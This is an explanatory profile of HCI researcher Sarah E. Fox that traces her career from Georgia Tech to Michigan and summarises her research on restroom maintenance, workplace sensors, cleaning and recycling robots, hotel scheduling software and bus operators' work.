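# Sarah E. Fox: career and research on labor and automation

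## Who is Sarah E. Fox, and where has she worked?

Sarah E. Fox is a researcher in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that covers how people use computing systems and how to design them. She studies how AI and automation affect frontline jobs such as cleaning and bus driving, and how workers in those jobs can get a say in the technology. She has been an associate professor at the University of Michigan's School of Information since 25 August 2026. Before that, she was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, in the Human-Computer Interaction Institute (HCII), a department of the School of Computer Science.

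Her name is common enough to cause mix-ups. The University of Washington's library record for her dissertation, Fox (2018), *Maintaining the Menstruating Body*, gives her full name, Sarah Elizabeth Fox. She signed the dissertation itself, and at least one workshop paper from 2017, as "Sarah Fox", and by 2019 she was publishing as "Sarah E. Fox". The computer science bibliography dblp also lists her publications under *Sarah E. Fox*, with Carnegie Mellon as her affiliation. The biography on her own website also places her at Carnegie Mellon, so a page that puts her in Pittsburgh may be about the right person but out of date.

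### The move to Michigan

Announcing Fox's appointment at Michigan, Hindi (2026) wrote in *UMSI Welcomes New 2026-27 faculty* that she would also hold the title of John Derby Evans Associate Professor of Information for five years, pending approval by the Board of Regents, which governs the university.

The regents had already approved Fox's appointment on 25 June, according to the agenda of the University of Michigan Regents' *June 2026 Regents’ Meeting* (2026). The June personnel list, the University of Michigan Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* (2026), lists her as associate professor of information, with tenure, from 25 August. Tenure is a permanent appointment that a university can end only in exceptional circumstances. A named professorship is an additional honor, often with some research money from a donor's gift.

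It is unconfirmed whether the regents have approved the named title. The June entry does not include it, and the University of Michigan Regents' *Summary of Personnel Actions* for July (2026) does not list Fox among its new, renewed or additional appointments. The regents met again on 1 September, but the University of Michigan Regents' *September 2026 Regents’ Special Meeting* (2026) lists only the election of a new president on the agenda. Her staff profile, the University of Michigan School of Information's *Sarah Fox*, gives her title only as "Associate Professor of Information", but this is weak evidence because universities can be slow to update such pages. For now, the shorter title is the safe one to use.

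Fox's named title gives some idea of why Michigan hired her. In September 2025 a member of the School of Information, Krupka (2025), in *John Derby Evans Professorship in Information (Assistant or Associate Professor)*, invited applications from people who study technology and society, with a deadline of 1 November. Fox was probably hired through that search, since the title and rank both match. The suggested topics ranged from generative AI and social media to ethics and policy. They did not include labor, but the list was explicitly open-ended, so Michigan seems to have been looking for a scholar of technology's social effects and hired one who studies work.

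Fox will have a colleague with related interests, Min Kyung Lee, who joins the school from the University of Texas at Austin in January 2027. Hindi notes that Lee did some of the earliest research on how algorithms change the way people and organizations make decisions.

### Two fields, and why conference papers matter

Hindi describes Fox's work as a bridge between HCI and science and technology studies. The two fields ask different questions about the same objects.

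HCI developed as computers came into use in the workplace. In their conference workshop proposal *Worker-Centered Design*, Fox, Khovanskaya and colleagues (2020) point out that HCI researchers have long studied how people work together, in settings as different as airline cockpits and remote teams that share software. In much of this research, the researcher watches people do a task, finds out where the system gets in their way, and proposes or builds a better one.

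Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how social, political and economic circumstances shape science and technology, and how science and technology affect society. Like historians, sociologists and anthropologists, its scholars work mostly through archives, interviews and long observation. If a soap dispenser counts how often people wash their hands, an HCI researcher might ask whether the count is accurate and whether anyone can understand the display. Someone trained in STS would more likely ask who requested the counter, who can see the numbers, and what happens to an employee whose numbers are low.

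The fields have overlapped for decades, and work is one of the subjects they share. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss of nurses who wanted recognition for how much they did. To get it, the nurses had to make their work visible, but visibility could also bring closer surveillance and new demands that they account for themselves. They also wanted to keep some discretion. A designer who tries to "support" nurses with a better record-keeping system will face this problem, and testing the screens won't reveal it.

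There is also friction between the fields. HCI researchers borrowed ethnography, the study of a group by spending long periods among its members, from anthropology. In 2006, the HCI researcher Paul Dourish complained that the field judged such studies by whether they ended in "implications for design", meaning specifications that an engineer could use, and so neglected much of what ethnography is good for. Fox (2018) takes up this complaint in *Maintaining the Menstruating Body*. In response, she kept designing things but used them to ask questions about power and position, with less concern for delivering a finished product.

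Much of Fox's publication list consists of conference papers, which hiring and tenure committees in computing treat much as other fields treat journal articles. Authors submit complete papers, reviewers judge them, and many are rejected. The accepted papers appear in published proceedings. In most of the humanities and social sciences, by contrast, a conference talk is a preview, and the journal article that follows is what counts. The usual explanation for the difference is that computing changes faster than most journals can review papers. The conferences that matter most for Fox are CHI, on computing and people in general; CSCW, on cooperative work; and DIS, on the design of interactive systems.

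*Managerial Visions*, which Fox wrote with Kiley Sobel and Daniela Rosner, is a 15-page paper in the main proceedings of CHI 2019. The 2020 workshop proposal appeared in a companion volume of "extended abstracts", which carries less weight than the main proceedings. The distinction between conferences and journals has also become less clear. For example, a 2025 paper on bus transit that she wrote with Hunter Akridge and others appeared in a journal called *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. (The ACM, or Association for Computing Machinery, is the main professional society in computing.) She has also published in journals outside computing, such as *Design Issues* and *New Media and Society*.

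The University of Washington's library restricted Fox's dissertation to its own users for five years, until November 2023. The CHI paper *Managerial Visions* shares its title with the dissertation's second chapter, so most people outside the university who knew the chapter's argument during those years probably knew it from the paper.

### Georgia Tech and the University of Washington

The earliest record of her career is an undated page from the Intel Science & Technology Center for Social Computing, a university research network that Intel funded. It lists her as a second-year master's student in Digital Media at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, with an interest in examining power through the design of technology. She probably completed the degree, since she was already in her second year and went on to a doctoral program, but the degree and its date are unconfirmed. The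 biography on her own website mentions only the doctorate.

Fox kept up her connection with Georgia Tech, and in her dissertation she thanks four people from there as "lifelong colleagues": Christopher Le Dantec, Mariam Asad, Thomas Lodato and Rebecca Rolfe. Le Dantec has a doctorate in human-centered computing, and by 2017 he was an associate professor in the university's School of Literature, Media, and Communication (Le Dantec, 2017, *Christopher A. Le Dantec Complete CV*). His position there suggests that Fox trained among people from a mix of fields.

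Fox earned her doctorate in 2018 from the Department of Human Centered Design & Engineering at the University of Washington in Seattle. Her dissertation is about access to menstrual products and the upkeep of public restrooms. Three National Science Foundation grants supported the research.

Daniela Rosner chaired the committee and seems to have been Fox's most important mentor. She has a fine arts degree in graphic design, a master's in computer science and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley. She co-directs the Tactile and Tactical Design (TAT) Lab, where Fox was a member. According to the lab's *Daniela Rosner*, she studies the social, political and material circumstances in which people develop and use technology, and she wrote *Critical Fabulations*, a book about reworking design methods.

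One of Rosner's projects illustrates the approach of making objects as a way of doing research on labor. Early computers stored data in core memory, a grid of tiny magnetic rings with wires threaded through them by hand. Rosner, Samantha Shorey and others wove core memory themselves, together with participants. The weaving showed how much bodily skill the work took and how far engineers had relied on women to do it, and it made the familiar story of the lone inventor harder to believe. Fox took a similar approach in her dissertation, building networked devices alongside her fieldwork among maintenance staff and activists.

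The other four members of the reading committee each fit a part of her method:

- Carl DiSalvo, a design scholar at Georgia Tech, is best known for the idea of "adversarial design", in which designers make objects that open up political disagreements. Fox credits him with encouraging her to follow her convictions, and calls him the kind of mentor she hopes to be.
- Edward "Tad" Hirsch has designed technology for activists, including a text-messaging system for street protesters. Fox writes that his design work and scholarship shaped her own.
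- Charlotte Lee studies how people cooperate through computing systems, particularly in science. Her course on qualitative methods was Fox's introduction to ethnography.
- David Ribes comes from STS and studies the infrastructure behind scientific research, including the long and mostly unnoticed labor of keeping it going. Fox thanks him for helping her find clarity in muddled thoughts.

Megan Finn, who was not on the reading committee, advised Fox through the main stages of her doctorate and encouraged her to look into the history of design.

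This list partly explains why Fox, a researcher in an engineering department, spent her time in restrooms and on activists' cycling tours. In her dissertation, she describes her method as "following the people", a phrase from the anthropologist George Marcus. She went where her subjects went and took up their practices to understand them.

Fox's fellow students in the TAT Lab were Shorey, Kristin Dew, Cynthia Bennett and Rafael Silva. Fox thanks Shorey for pushing her to think beyond her discipline, and Bennett for tenacity that reminded her to stay responsible in her scholarship. Kiley Sobel, a colleague from the same years, joined her for the early observations and interviews with maintenance staff and then co-authored *Managerial Visions*.

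### Berkeley, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon

Toward the end of her doctorate, Fox also spent time with researchers at UC Berkeley. She thanks nine "advisors and colleagues" there, including Eric Paulos, Kimiko Ryokai and John Chuang, but doesn't say which were advisors. She says only that their support was "more recent" than that of the others she thanks. It is unclear when she was at Berkeley and what formal position she held, if any.

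Her first known postdoctoral post was at UC San Diego, in both the Department of Communication and the Design Lab. This comes from *Sarah Fox*, an undated profile by Superbloom, a design nonprofit that gave her a fellowship. Her fellowship project was about networked sensors that track the body. Its examples included soap dispensers whose manufacturers boasted of matching handwashing counts to employees' break records. The project description raises both the privacy of the people being tracked and the responsibilities of the workers who handle the data.

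San Diego was a good place to study such questions. Lilly Irani, in the same Department of Communication, co-founded Turkopticon, a tool for activism by people who do small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Irani later helped Fox organize the 2020 workshop.

By the time of that workshop proposal, written for the CHI conference of April 2020, Fox had moved to Carnegie Mellon as a Presidential Postdoctoral Fellow at the HCII. One of the proposal's references was retrieved on 16 October 2019, so she may have arrived by that autumn. If she went to San Diego directly after her doctorate, as seems likely, she was there for little more than a year. Two of her workshop co-organizers, Chinmay Kulkarni and Jodi Forlizzi, were already professors at the HCII. Kulkarni builds systems that help large numbers of people learn and work, and Forlizzi did much to establish design as a legitimate form of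 research in HCI.

Fox then stayed on as an assistant professor and directed a research group there, the Tech Solidarity Lab. She must have been appointed after the workshop proposal, and she held the post by 2025, when she appeared on the program of a festival in Austin with the biography in SXSW's *Sarah Fox*. That biography, the one on her own website, and Hindi's announcement all omit her starting date.

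These biographies also mention no research job in industry. The closest thing to one is the Intel-funded network that listed her while she was a master's student at Georgia Tech, but there is no sign that she ever worked for Intel.

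## How did research on public restrooms lead to research on labor and automation?

Fox came to labor by asking why public restrooms so often stock paper seat covers and so rarely stock tampons. To answer this, she had to find out who fills the dispensers, who gives those people their orders, and what equipment companies were trying to sell to the managers. Her dissertation explains how she became interested in menstrual products, but explaining her later move to labor and automation relies more on inference from the order of her papers and the changes between them.

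### Early papers on exclusion

Her first papers as a doctoral student were about people whom technology leaves out. In *Hacking Culture, Not Devices*, Fox, Ulgado and Rosner (2015) studied feminist hackerspaces on the US West Coast. Hackerspaces are shared workshops for programming, electronics and other making, and their members are often white, male and college-educated. Women set up the feminist ones partly because they had felt uncomfortable or unsafe in the others. A later version of the study was a zine, a self-published photocopied magazine, which Burek, Foster and colleagues (2017) reprinted in *Making Things and Drawing Boundaries*. Its argument is that members had moved beyond asking how women could get into technical work and were also asking why technical work that women already did went unrecognized. This argument is the closest her early work comes to labor research.

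In *Social Justice-Oriented Interaction Design* (2016), Dombrowski, Harmon and Fox argued that designers who take on large social problems should ask who benefits and who is burdened, and should expect conflict over the answer. They grouped design strategies under six dimensions of justice: transformation, recognition, reciprocity, enablement, distribution and accountability.

In *Parody in Place* (2018), Fox, Lampe and Rosner invented a company called Dork Posters. Its maps of Seattle filled the outline of each neighborhood with text from a technology platform, such as the business Yelp ranked as the "best match". They wanted designers to question data they usually took for granted, and this partly worked at a designers' event. Many visitors asked where the data came from, but one responded to the map's racial layer by calling for more data on other things, which the researchers interpreted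 as a way of avoiding the subject of race.

Fox was also organizing workshops on similar themes, starting with *Exploring social justice, design, and HCI* (Fox, Asad and colleagues, 2016). *Social justice and design* (Fox, Dimond and colleagues, 2017), the summary of the next workshop, mentions earlier research on "less visible forms of maintenance practice." Dombrowski helped organize the first workshop and Lilly Irani the second, and both joined Fox again in 2020.

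### How the dissertation came about

Fox traces the topic to her hackerspace research, in an account that doesn't mention labor. While preparing her zine, she read others that members had made, including "Period Zine", in which contributors wrote about menstruation and made fun of period-tracking apps. Campaigns to repeal the "tampon tax", the sales tax on menstrual products, were often in the news. Friends told her about All Cycles, a Seattle group that collected menstrual products for people without stable housing. She also kept seeing online ads for absorbent underwear and eventually clicked on one.

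Labor comes up in Fox's research questions. The first is what social arrangements, values and labor practices give rise to "menstrual resources", her term for whatever is set up to support people who menstruate. The second is what material and political practices keep those resources going, and in a public restroom that upkeep is somebody's job.

For her fieldwork, Fox volunteered weekly at two day centers in Seattle, where people could use restrooms, showers and laundry machines for free. She handed out soap and tampons and cleaned alongside the custodians, for a total of six months over two years. She also inspected 46 restrooms, interviewed municipal maintenance staff 15 times, and had short conversations with 35 restroom users.

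She packed and delivered kits with local activist groups and testified before a committee of the Washington State Senate. She spent a week driving the support car for activists cycling from Birmingham, Alabama, to Atlanta and teaching people about reusable products along the way. She spent another week at a startup in Los Angeles, conducted 17 interviews with entrepreneurs, and visited the country's largest manufacturer of menstrual product dispensers.

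Fox was skeptical of the startups. Many promised to donate products to people who couldn't afford them, which she called "trickle down access", and she found that they largely escaped accountability for their promises. She also noticed that the same accident had different consequences depending on a woman's job. The head of an underwear company said her product originated when she stained her skirt in a business meeting, while a 911 call taker in Georgia lost her job after staining an office chair.

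### Managerial vision

The second chapter is about the work of cleaning, stocking and repairing restrooms, and about the people who control it. Managers and custodians sometimes disagreed about the reasons for a policy, such as Seattle's practice of locking many of its park restrooms for several months starting in late fall. Managers told Fox that this kept the pipes from freezing, but several custodians said the real purpose was to save on wages, because the city could then employ a small permanent crew and hire seasonal workers for the summer.

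Managers also had much discretion over who got what. Until the 1990s, soap in park restrooms was a "courtesy" that each area supervisor could choose whether to provide. One community center manager, whom Fox calls Jean, bought pads out of petty cash and gave them mostly to teenagers. Jean had also fought condom dispensers, and gave people sleeping on the center's lawn ten minutes to leave before she called the police. Fox uses the term "managerial vision" to describe how such ideas of supervisory control shape restrooms and their equipment.

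Sensors could make this control much more detailed. A sales executive at a hygiene-products company told Fox that restrooms were "going to IoT", the internet of things, which refers to everyday objects with sensors and a network connection. The company's newest soap dispenser checked handwashing against employees' restroom breaks. The executive called this "self-governance". Fox points out that the "self" was the equipment, which would take over watching employees.

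The executive also told Fox that the disposable pad existed because First Lady Edith Wilson had paid to find a use for surplus bandages after World War I. Fox checked this against museum archives and found that disposable pads were decades older. The American company in the story had got the idea from wartime nurses who used bandages as pads, but the executive's version gave the credit to people more like himself.

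The soap dispenser mainly monitored office workers. For cleaners, the more important product was Onvation, which the paper-goods company Kimberly-Clark developed with IBM. Its sensors tracked how full the dispensers were and how many people visited a restroom, and sent the results to a manager's dashboard. At a trade show in 2017, company representatives said that the system would help put staff "when and where they're needed" and that custodians with an iPad would feel more like service technicians.

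Fox saw a risk that software would set cleaners' hours according to restroom traffic. Custodians might learn their weekly schedule only a few days ahead, with little time to arrange childcare. They might also lose pay when the system sent them home during a lull. Used this way, Onvation would automate part of the supervisor's job, while people would still do the cleaning. Researchers now call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time or evaluate work.

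The evidence for the risk is indirect. Fox learned about Onvation from the company's marketing, the trade-show recording, and a Seattle facilities organization that had heard the sales pitch. Her account of how irregular scheduling affects people relies on reports about Starbucks and other chains. The chapter gives good reasons to worry about cleaners' schedules but doesn't document a cleaner whose schedule Onvation changed.

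### Riot, a sensor for a different purpose

Fox then built her own restroom sensor with a small team of graduate students. She called it Riot, for "reparative Internet of Things". Two distance sensors inside an ordinary dispenser, one for pads and one for tampons, measured the gap that widened as people took products out. The device used these measurements to calculate how many products were left and sent the number to a public online map. The team ruled out cameras to protect people's privacy. They cut the cost from about $95 to $45 by changing components.

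Riot had a lot in common technically with Onvation, but anyone could see Riot's data. A student group, the Womxn's Action Commission, wanted usage figures to estimate what free products would cost the university. Two members of a city parks crew thought Riot would be one more thing for vandals to break and for them to fix, and said they would rather have less equipment in restrooms. The university's facilities staff were enthusiastic about Riot, and in the week of the first installation they also heard Kimberly-Clark's pitch for smart restrooms.

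Fox and her colleague Rafael Silva installed Riot twice at the University of Washington between September and December 2017. On one visit, a building manager called Felicia opened the dispenser and found it empty. When Fox asked for products to put in it, Felicia said, "Oh, you need those?" She had thought the device would solve the problem by itself. The nearest tampons were at least half a mile away. While Felicia went to get them, Fox found a note that someone had left on the machine months earlier: "Empty July 2017 :(".

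Custodians passing by asked whether filling the machine was their job. It wasn't, because the university allowed only building managers or their superiors to open dispensers that took coins. These people each looked after several buildings and often didn't get around to filling the machines. The custodians were in the restrooms anyway and knew them best, but they weren't trusted with the money, though the coin box Felicia counted held $2.25.

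The dispenser was empty because of a rule about which workers could handle cash, and a better sensor would only have reported that it was empty. Still, Felicia hoped the data would show her superiors how hard the machines were to maintain. The university later tried free products in some restrooms, which removed the need for coins there.

At the end of this episode, Fox wonders whether she would have focused more on "class or labor relations" if she had known about these conditions sooner. She adds that she probably wouldn't have discovered them without the slow process of designing and installing the device. Her question is the clearest sign in her own words of where her research was heading, though it concerns a finished project, not plans for the next one. Other researchers probably also learned about Riot from *Beyond the Prototype* (Fox, Silva and Rosner, 2018), a conference paper whose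 subtitle mentions maintenance and collective responsibility.

### From restrooms to workplaces

Fox kept working on restroom sensors at UC San Diego, where her fellowship project, "Care & IoT", examined the handwashing monitors. *Managerial Visions*, which she published from there with Sobel and Rosner in 2019, reuses much of the dissertation's second chapter but puts more emphasis on work. It defines managerial visions as "ways of seeing that structure labor, enforce compliance, and define access to resources".

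They adapted the idea from the anthropologist Charles Goodwin, who wrote about "professional vision", or how members of a profession learn to see what matters to it. An archaeologist, for example, sees evidence in dirt. Goodwin's more troubling case was the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King in Los Angeles. The defense's expert witness took the jurors through the video in such detail that the violence came to look like ordinary police practice, which helped persuade them to acquit. Fox and colleagues suggest that managers also have a trained way of seeing, and that companies build it into the products they sell to managers.

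The paper also connects restrooms with other workplaces. It discusses Amazon's patents for wristbands that would prompt warehouse workers to move more efficiently, and research by the sociologist Karen Levy on truckers, whose employers can use monitoring data to dispute what drivers say about their working conditions. It notes that immigrants and women of color make up a growing share of janitors, so new monitoring would fall on people whose work is already heavily surveilled and given little respect.

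The change in emphasis is clearest in the endings. The dissertation chapter ends with the suggestion that designers may need new ways to examine how restrooms operate and for whom. The paper ends with the questions of what worker protections HCI could propose and how researchers could help coalitions already pushing for change.

Despite these concerns, the paper contains little from the workers' side. The authors say they learned most from the people who managed restrooms, and they concentrate on why managers buy such technology. They also promise to describe how some workers challenged designs imposed from above, but they never do so in the discussion section. Learning what cleaners thought of the sensors, or what they would build instead, would have required another study.

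### The 2020 proposal for worker-centered design

Fox first used the term "worker-centered design" in a workshop proposal written with colleagues for CHI 2020. The term describes research and design that start from the needs and knowledge of workers rather than those of managers or vendors. The name wasn't quite settled yet, as the proposal lists "worker-oriented design" among its keywords.

Fox had seven co-organizers. Besides Irani, Dombrowski, Chinmay Kulkarni and Jodi Forlizzi, they were Vera Khovanskaya of Cornell, who had studied what today's worker advocates could learn from the tactics of industrial unions; Clara Crivellaro of Newcastle University, who led a network on social justice and technology; and Niloufar Salehi of UC Berkeley, who worked on digital labor and collective action. They planned to discuss five questions:

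- How can researchers reduce the environmental and social harm to workers who produce technology?
- How can they design for "good" jobs?
- How can they contribute to coalitions that already exist?
- How can they get enough funding to study large and scattered groups of workers?
- How can they inform policy that affects the conditions of digital labor?

The third question is almost the same as the one at the end of *Managerial Visions*. The last question also follows from that paper, specifically from its complaint that few HCI researchers tried to change regulation.

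The organizers bring up automation as part of the question about good jobs. They mention fears that AI will displace workers, but they don't oppose automation in general, as long as labor has a part in creating and negotiating the jobs that come next. They accept that workers' advocates may want machines to take over dangerous or unhealthy tasks. These concerns are much broader than those about restroom sensors, which threatened cleaners' schedules and privacy more than their jobs.

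Much of the approach came from participatory design, in which designers develop technology with the people who will use it or be affected by it. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers such as Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng did this with trade unions. They worried that employers would use computers to break up skilled work and control it more closely, and they wanted systems that respected workers' skills. *Managerial Visions* had already cited this tradition, and the workshop organizers hoped to develop a modern version of it.

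The proposal discusses Uber drivers, people who remove violent material from social media, and people who take apart electronic waste. Many of them are contractors or have no stable employer, which makes it harder for researchers to find a union to work with. The organizers therefore also wanted to discuss how to design places where workers could organize without fear of retaliation.

The proposal cites the restroom paper to support the claim that on-demand platforms bring new kinds of managerial control and ignore some of the work people do. By then, Fox evidently saw her restroom findings as relevant to other jobs. But her biography in the same document says that she studies how technology challenges or spreads "social exclusions", and doesn't mention labor. She probably came to study labor gradually, as her interest in exclusion led her to workplaces, and began to organize research on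 labor before she described herself as a specialist in it.

The workshop was scheduled for late April 2020 in Honolulu. By then the COVID-19 pandemic had stopped most travel, and whether the organizers held it in another form is unconfirmed. The pandemic also drew attention to jobs that had to continue in person, which people began to call essential work. These included cleaning, recycling and transit work, and Fox's first field sites for her research on labor and automation were in jobs like these.

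## What have her studies of cleaners, hotel staff and bus operators found?

When Fox began her fieldwork on automation in June 2020, most of what the public read about cleaning and recycling robots came from the people who sold or bought them. *Discarded Labor* (2021), by Spektor, Rodriguez, Fox and others, draws on 80 American news articles from the previous five years and their 179 pictures. The articles quoted almost no workers. The pictures tended to show executives posing, robots with nobody near them, or workers facing huge piles of trash.

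The team wanted to know what those workers were doing, so they picked two places that were introducing robots during the pandemic. One was an airport in the Rust Belt, which they did not name. The other was a recycling plant in the South. Samantha Shorey, Fox's friend from graduate school, did much of the fieldwork there with Dominique Montiel Valle, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin.

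### Floor-cleaning robots at an airport

In March 2020 a robotics company gave the airport four robots that scrubbed floors and disinfected them with ultraviolet light. The airport paid nothing, and in return the company could test early software and new parts there. The pandemic had left only about ten of the airport's 79 janitors at work.

*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) describes 20 months of research at the airport. The team followed managers for a few hours at a time and interviewed administrators and the company's engineers. Realizing that they were still missing the janitors' side, they held two half-hour workshops before the morning shift, with 16 janitors in total. To get people talking, they brought comic strips based on what they had seen, some with blank thought bubbles. They also spent four and a half hours with each of two staff members on the job.

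The janitors thought the robots were better suited to quieter places. If passengers walked too close, or a new sign blocked the route, a robot might stop suddenly, jerk back and forth, or spill water. Somebody had to deal with a spill immediately because a passenger could slip and sue.

Keeping a robot going took roughly these steps:

1. The day shift put the robot out on floors that the night shift had just polished.
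2. Janitors watched for trouble while doing their own routes, which they had to complete four times a shift.
3. When the robot stopped, a janitor radioed a shift manager, since only one or two managers had proper training. Managers also radioed janitors to come and clean up.
4. Someone mopped the floor and got the robot moving again.
5. If it kept failing, staff sometimes emptied its water tank and took off its scrubbers.
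6. If it needed repair, a manager put it in storage for the company's technician.

After step 5, the robot could move around with its ultraviolet light on, but it no longer had the parts that picked up dirt. To passengers, it would still have appeared to be cleaning the airport.

The technician usually came on days when Antoni, the manager with the most training, was off, so Antoni's workaround for step 6 was to lay an unused scrubber over the faulty part. If it had moved when he came back, he knew that someone had looked at the robot. (All the names are pseudonyms.)

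Even Antoni's training had gaps. He went through the airport's 14-item maintenance checklist with the researchers and circled five tasks that nobody had taught him. The company also changed the robots' software remotely without telling him when. He and another manager blamed these updates for four incidents, including one in which a robot ran into a concession stand, but this would be hard to check without knowing the dates of the updates.

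The janitors suggested several improvements. One, Scott, wanted formal training so that he wouldn't have to keep radioing a manager. Four others suggested an app that would let them send a robot off its fixed route to clean up a coffee spill, for example. Another suggestion was to hire someone to look after the robots full-time, though Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) had written in *AI and Essential Labor* that a dedicated staff member already followed the robots. Perhaps that arrangement had ended by the time of the workshops, or the janitors didn't think it was enough.

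Some of the trouble arose because the airport's administrators insisted on running the robots during the day, even as passengers returned. The company had designed them for places with little foot traffic. Several janitors concluded that the robots were "just for show". The airport's marketing team partly supported this view, telling the researchers that one goal was to signal to passengers that it was safe to travel.

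Administrators also believed they had calmed people's fears about losing their jobs, but most workshop participants were still worried. Geoff, who had been reluctant to speak at first, said the airport should have hired two people instead of buying a machine, though the robots were free.

It is hard to tell from this study how much work the robots created overall. One janitor complained that their routine took ten minutes longer, but Kang and Fox didn't measure how much scrubbing the robots saved. Janitors had each taken on two or three more tasks, partly because of the robots and partly because so many colleagues were gone. The robots might have saved labor in total and still made the day worse for the janitors who had to clean up after them.

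### Recycling robots and the idea of patchwork

The recycling plant had two robots that used AI to recognize valuable plastics, such as milk jugs, and suction to lift them off a conveyor belt. According to *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* (UT Austin's Moody College, 2023), the plant had to keep a human sorter beside the robots nearly all the time to collect what they dropped or missed. Almost all of the plant's sorters were Latina women.

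Workers pulled unsuitable trash off the line before it reached the robots, and others checked what came out afterward. The sorters developed a routine of checking the robots every ten minutes, and they told supervisors and the repair crew when something was wrong. They also made their own tools for freeing trash stuck in the machinery. Even so, Spektor and colleagues report that the plant ran an average of one extra day a month to make up for time lost to repairs.

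Montiel Valle, who speaks Spanish, visited weekly and got to know the sorters. Many were proud of their work and knew the machines' quirks in detail. Executives who visited each month admired the robots, but Shorey said the women were working faster and watching the robots in addition to doing their old jobs, for the same pay.

In *Patchwork*, Fox, Shorey and colleagues (2023) combined the two sites and called this work "patchwork", the human labor that fills the gap between what an AI system is supposed to do and what it does. It includes adjusting the machine and its surroundings and diagnosing and fixing problems, and it continues for as long as the machine is in use.

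The paper distinguishes three kinds of patchwork (compensating, observation and collaborative), according to *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study of retail work that builds on it. Workers compensate for a machine's failure when they mop up a robot's spill. Collaborative patchwork helps the machine succeed, as when a sorter turns a bottle so that a robotic arm can grip it. Observation is easy to overlook because a worker watching a robot may seem to be doing nothing.

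Patchwork also conceals the machine's shortcomings, and so conceals the worker, a point that *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) attributes to Fox and her co-authors. If a sorter catches every bottle that the robot drops, the plant's output looks fine, and a manager who sees only the output may credit the robot. This makes the pay problem harder to fix, because the better people are at patchwork, the less evidence there is that it is needed.

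Two workplaces can't show how common any of this is. The early evidence also came mostly from management, as the 11 people interviewed in the first seven months were mainly managers and administrators. The team also observed the sites for 14 hours in that period. Later workshops and weekly visits to the plant helped correct the imbalance. *Pseudo-Automation* adds some support by describing similar work in shops, where technology shifts a task to someone else, such as a customer, and staff have to supervise, correct and sometimes confront that person.

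The airport robots recorded their own movements, and the team also worried that managers could use those records to check on the janitors. The researchers didn't report that the airport had done this. Fox returned to surveillance in a 2025 CSCW paper on how workers understand and resist it.

### Have the robots improved?

The fieldwork is several years old and AI has improved enormously since, but cleaning robots still seem to need people. For *Walking with Robots* (2026), Brown, Pelikan and Broth filmed two commercial models for six hours at a large European airport. One was sweeping near an empty gate when a plane arrived. The robot got stuck behind a luggage trolley in the crowd, and the cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. Staff also swept under benches where the robots couldn't go, and sometimes cleaned again where a robot had already been.

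Brown and colleagues deliberately looked for revealing moments, so their study doesn't measure how often such robots fail, and they say the robots moved without problems much of the time. The European cleaners operated their robots themselves and preferred to run them at night, when the gates were quieter. At the American airport Fox studied, the janitors had neither the training nor the authority to make that choice. Much of the janitors' frustration might have gone away if the same robots had run on a different schedule.

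For *Robotic Sorting and Artificial Intelligence in Material Recovery Facilities*, Haldankar and Schumacher (2026) reviewed research and interviewed people in the recycling industry. They found that plants were moving away from robotic sorting because the robots were too slow and unreliable and had trouble gripping things. Plants were instead using AI without robots to detect materials, check quality and monitor the facility. The Next Web (2026), however, reports that purpose-built sorting systems do work, but need new plants or expensive refits. Some of these systems use air jets, which may partly explain why they work, since a jet of air doesn't have to grip anything.

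So I expect the details of patchwork to become outdated quickly. Workers won't have to mop up after robots that don't spill, or stand beside robotic arms if a plant removes them. The findings about training, schedules and pay depend much less on the robots' faults. Workers' fear of losing their jobs would presumably grow if the robots improved.

### Software that assigns hotel rooms

In hotels, Fox's group studied software rather than robots. Many hotels use a program that tells guest room attendants which rooms to clean, a form of algorithmic management. Attendants can have good reasons to object to it even when it works as the hotel intended.

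For *Designing for Wellbeing* (2023), Spektor, Fox and others interviewed unionized hotel attendants about one widely used program. Hotels were short of staff, partly because burnout and heavier workloads were driving people out. The researchers asked what would make the job good enough for people to stay, whereas a common response to the shortage was to automate more of the work.

The attendants suggested changes to the program, which the researchers grouped under three aspects of wellbeing: self-efficacy (a person's sense that they can do their job well), transparency about how the program makes its decisions, and workload. All three can matter at once, for example if the program sends an attendant to a room two floors away when the one next door is also empty and dirty. She may have to push a heavy cart further than necessary. She can't tell whether there is a good reason for this, and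 she can't use her own knowledge of the building to choose a better order.

The attendants suggested ways to adapt the program rather than scrap it, which makes their ideas easier for a hotel to try. But the interviews can't show that the changes would reduce turnover. To test that, someone would have to build them into the program and compare turnover with and without them.

### What bus operators do besides steering

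In "The bus is nothing without us" (2024), Hunter Akridge, Fox and others examined the work that bus operators do, the push to automate it, and what would be left for operators to do if their main task were automated. The group's later papers included one on operators' health and safety and another on what happens when the equipment on a bus fails.

Tang, Akridge and colleagues (2025) asked bus operators to keep diaries for *At the Breaking Point*, the study of failures. Diaries can capture small problems that people might forget by the time of an interview. The entries covered radios, fare machines, wheelchair ramps and mobile data terminals, the onboard computers operators use during a route.

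The equipment gives a good idea of the job. Besides steering, operators have to:

- stay in contact with the control center;
- keep track of the route and schedule;
- deal with fares;
- get the ramp out for passengers who need it;
- decide what to do first when several things break;
- get help in an emergency.

When the radio failed in an emergency, some operators used their own phones. The transit system then depended on the operator having a charged phone and knowing whom to call. Tang and colleagues found that such failures caused delays, safety risks and stress. They see these failures as a warning for agencies adding electric buses and other new technology.

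The diaries were about failures, so they don't show how often an ordinary trip goes wrong. The broader point about automation doesn't depend on that number, because even a perfect self-driving system would only take over the steering. An agency that removed the operator would still need another machine, a remote worker or a passenger to do everything else on the list.

Akridge and Fox also write about "neoliberal automation". Neoliberal policies generally give markets and private companies a larger role in public services, so the term implies that transit automation is partly a question of politics and public budgets, which better sensors wouldn't settle.

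### Why AI might keep failing in undervalued jobs

People who think a job is simple are likely to underestimate what a machine must do to replace or assist the person doing it. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general argument. Fox is the third of its five authors. The paper appeared in *Big Data & Society* in 2026, according to Kawakami's blog post about it, *AI Failure Loops in devalued work* (2026).

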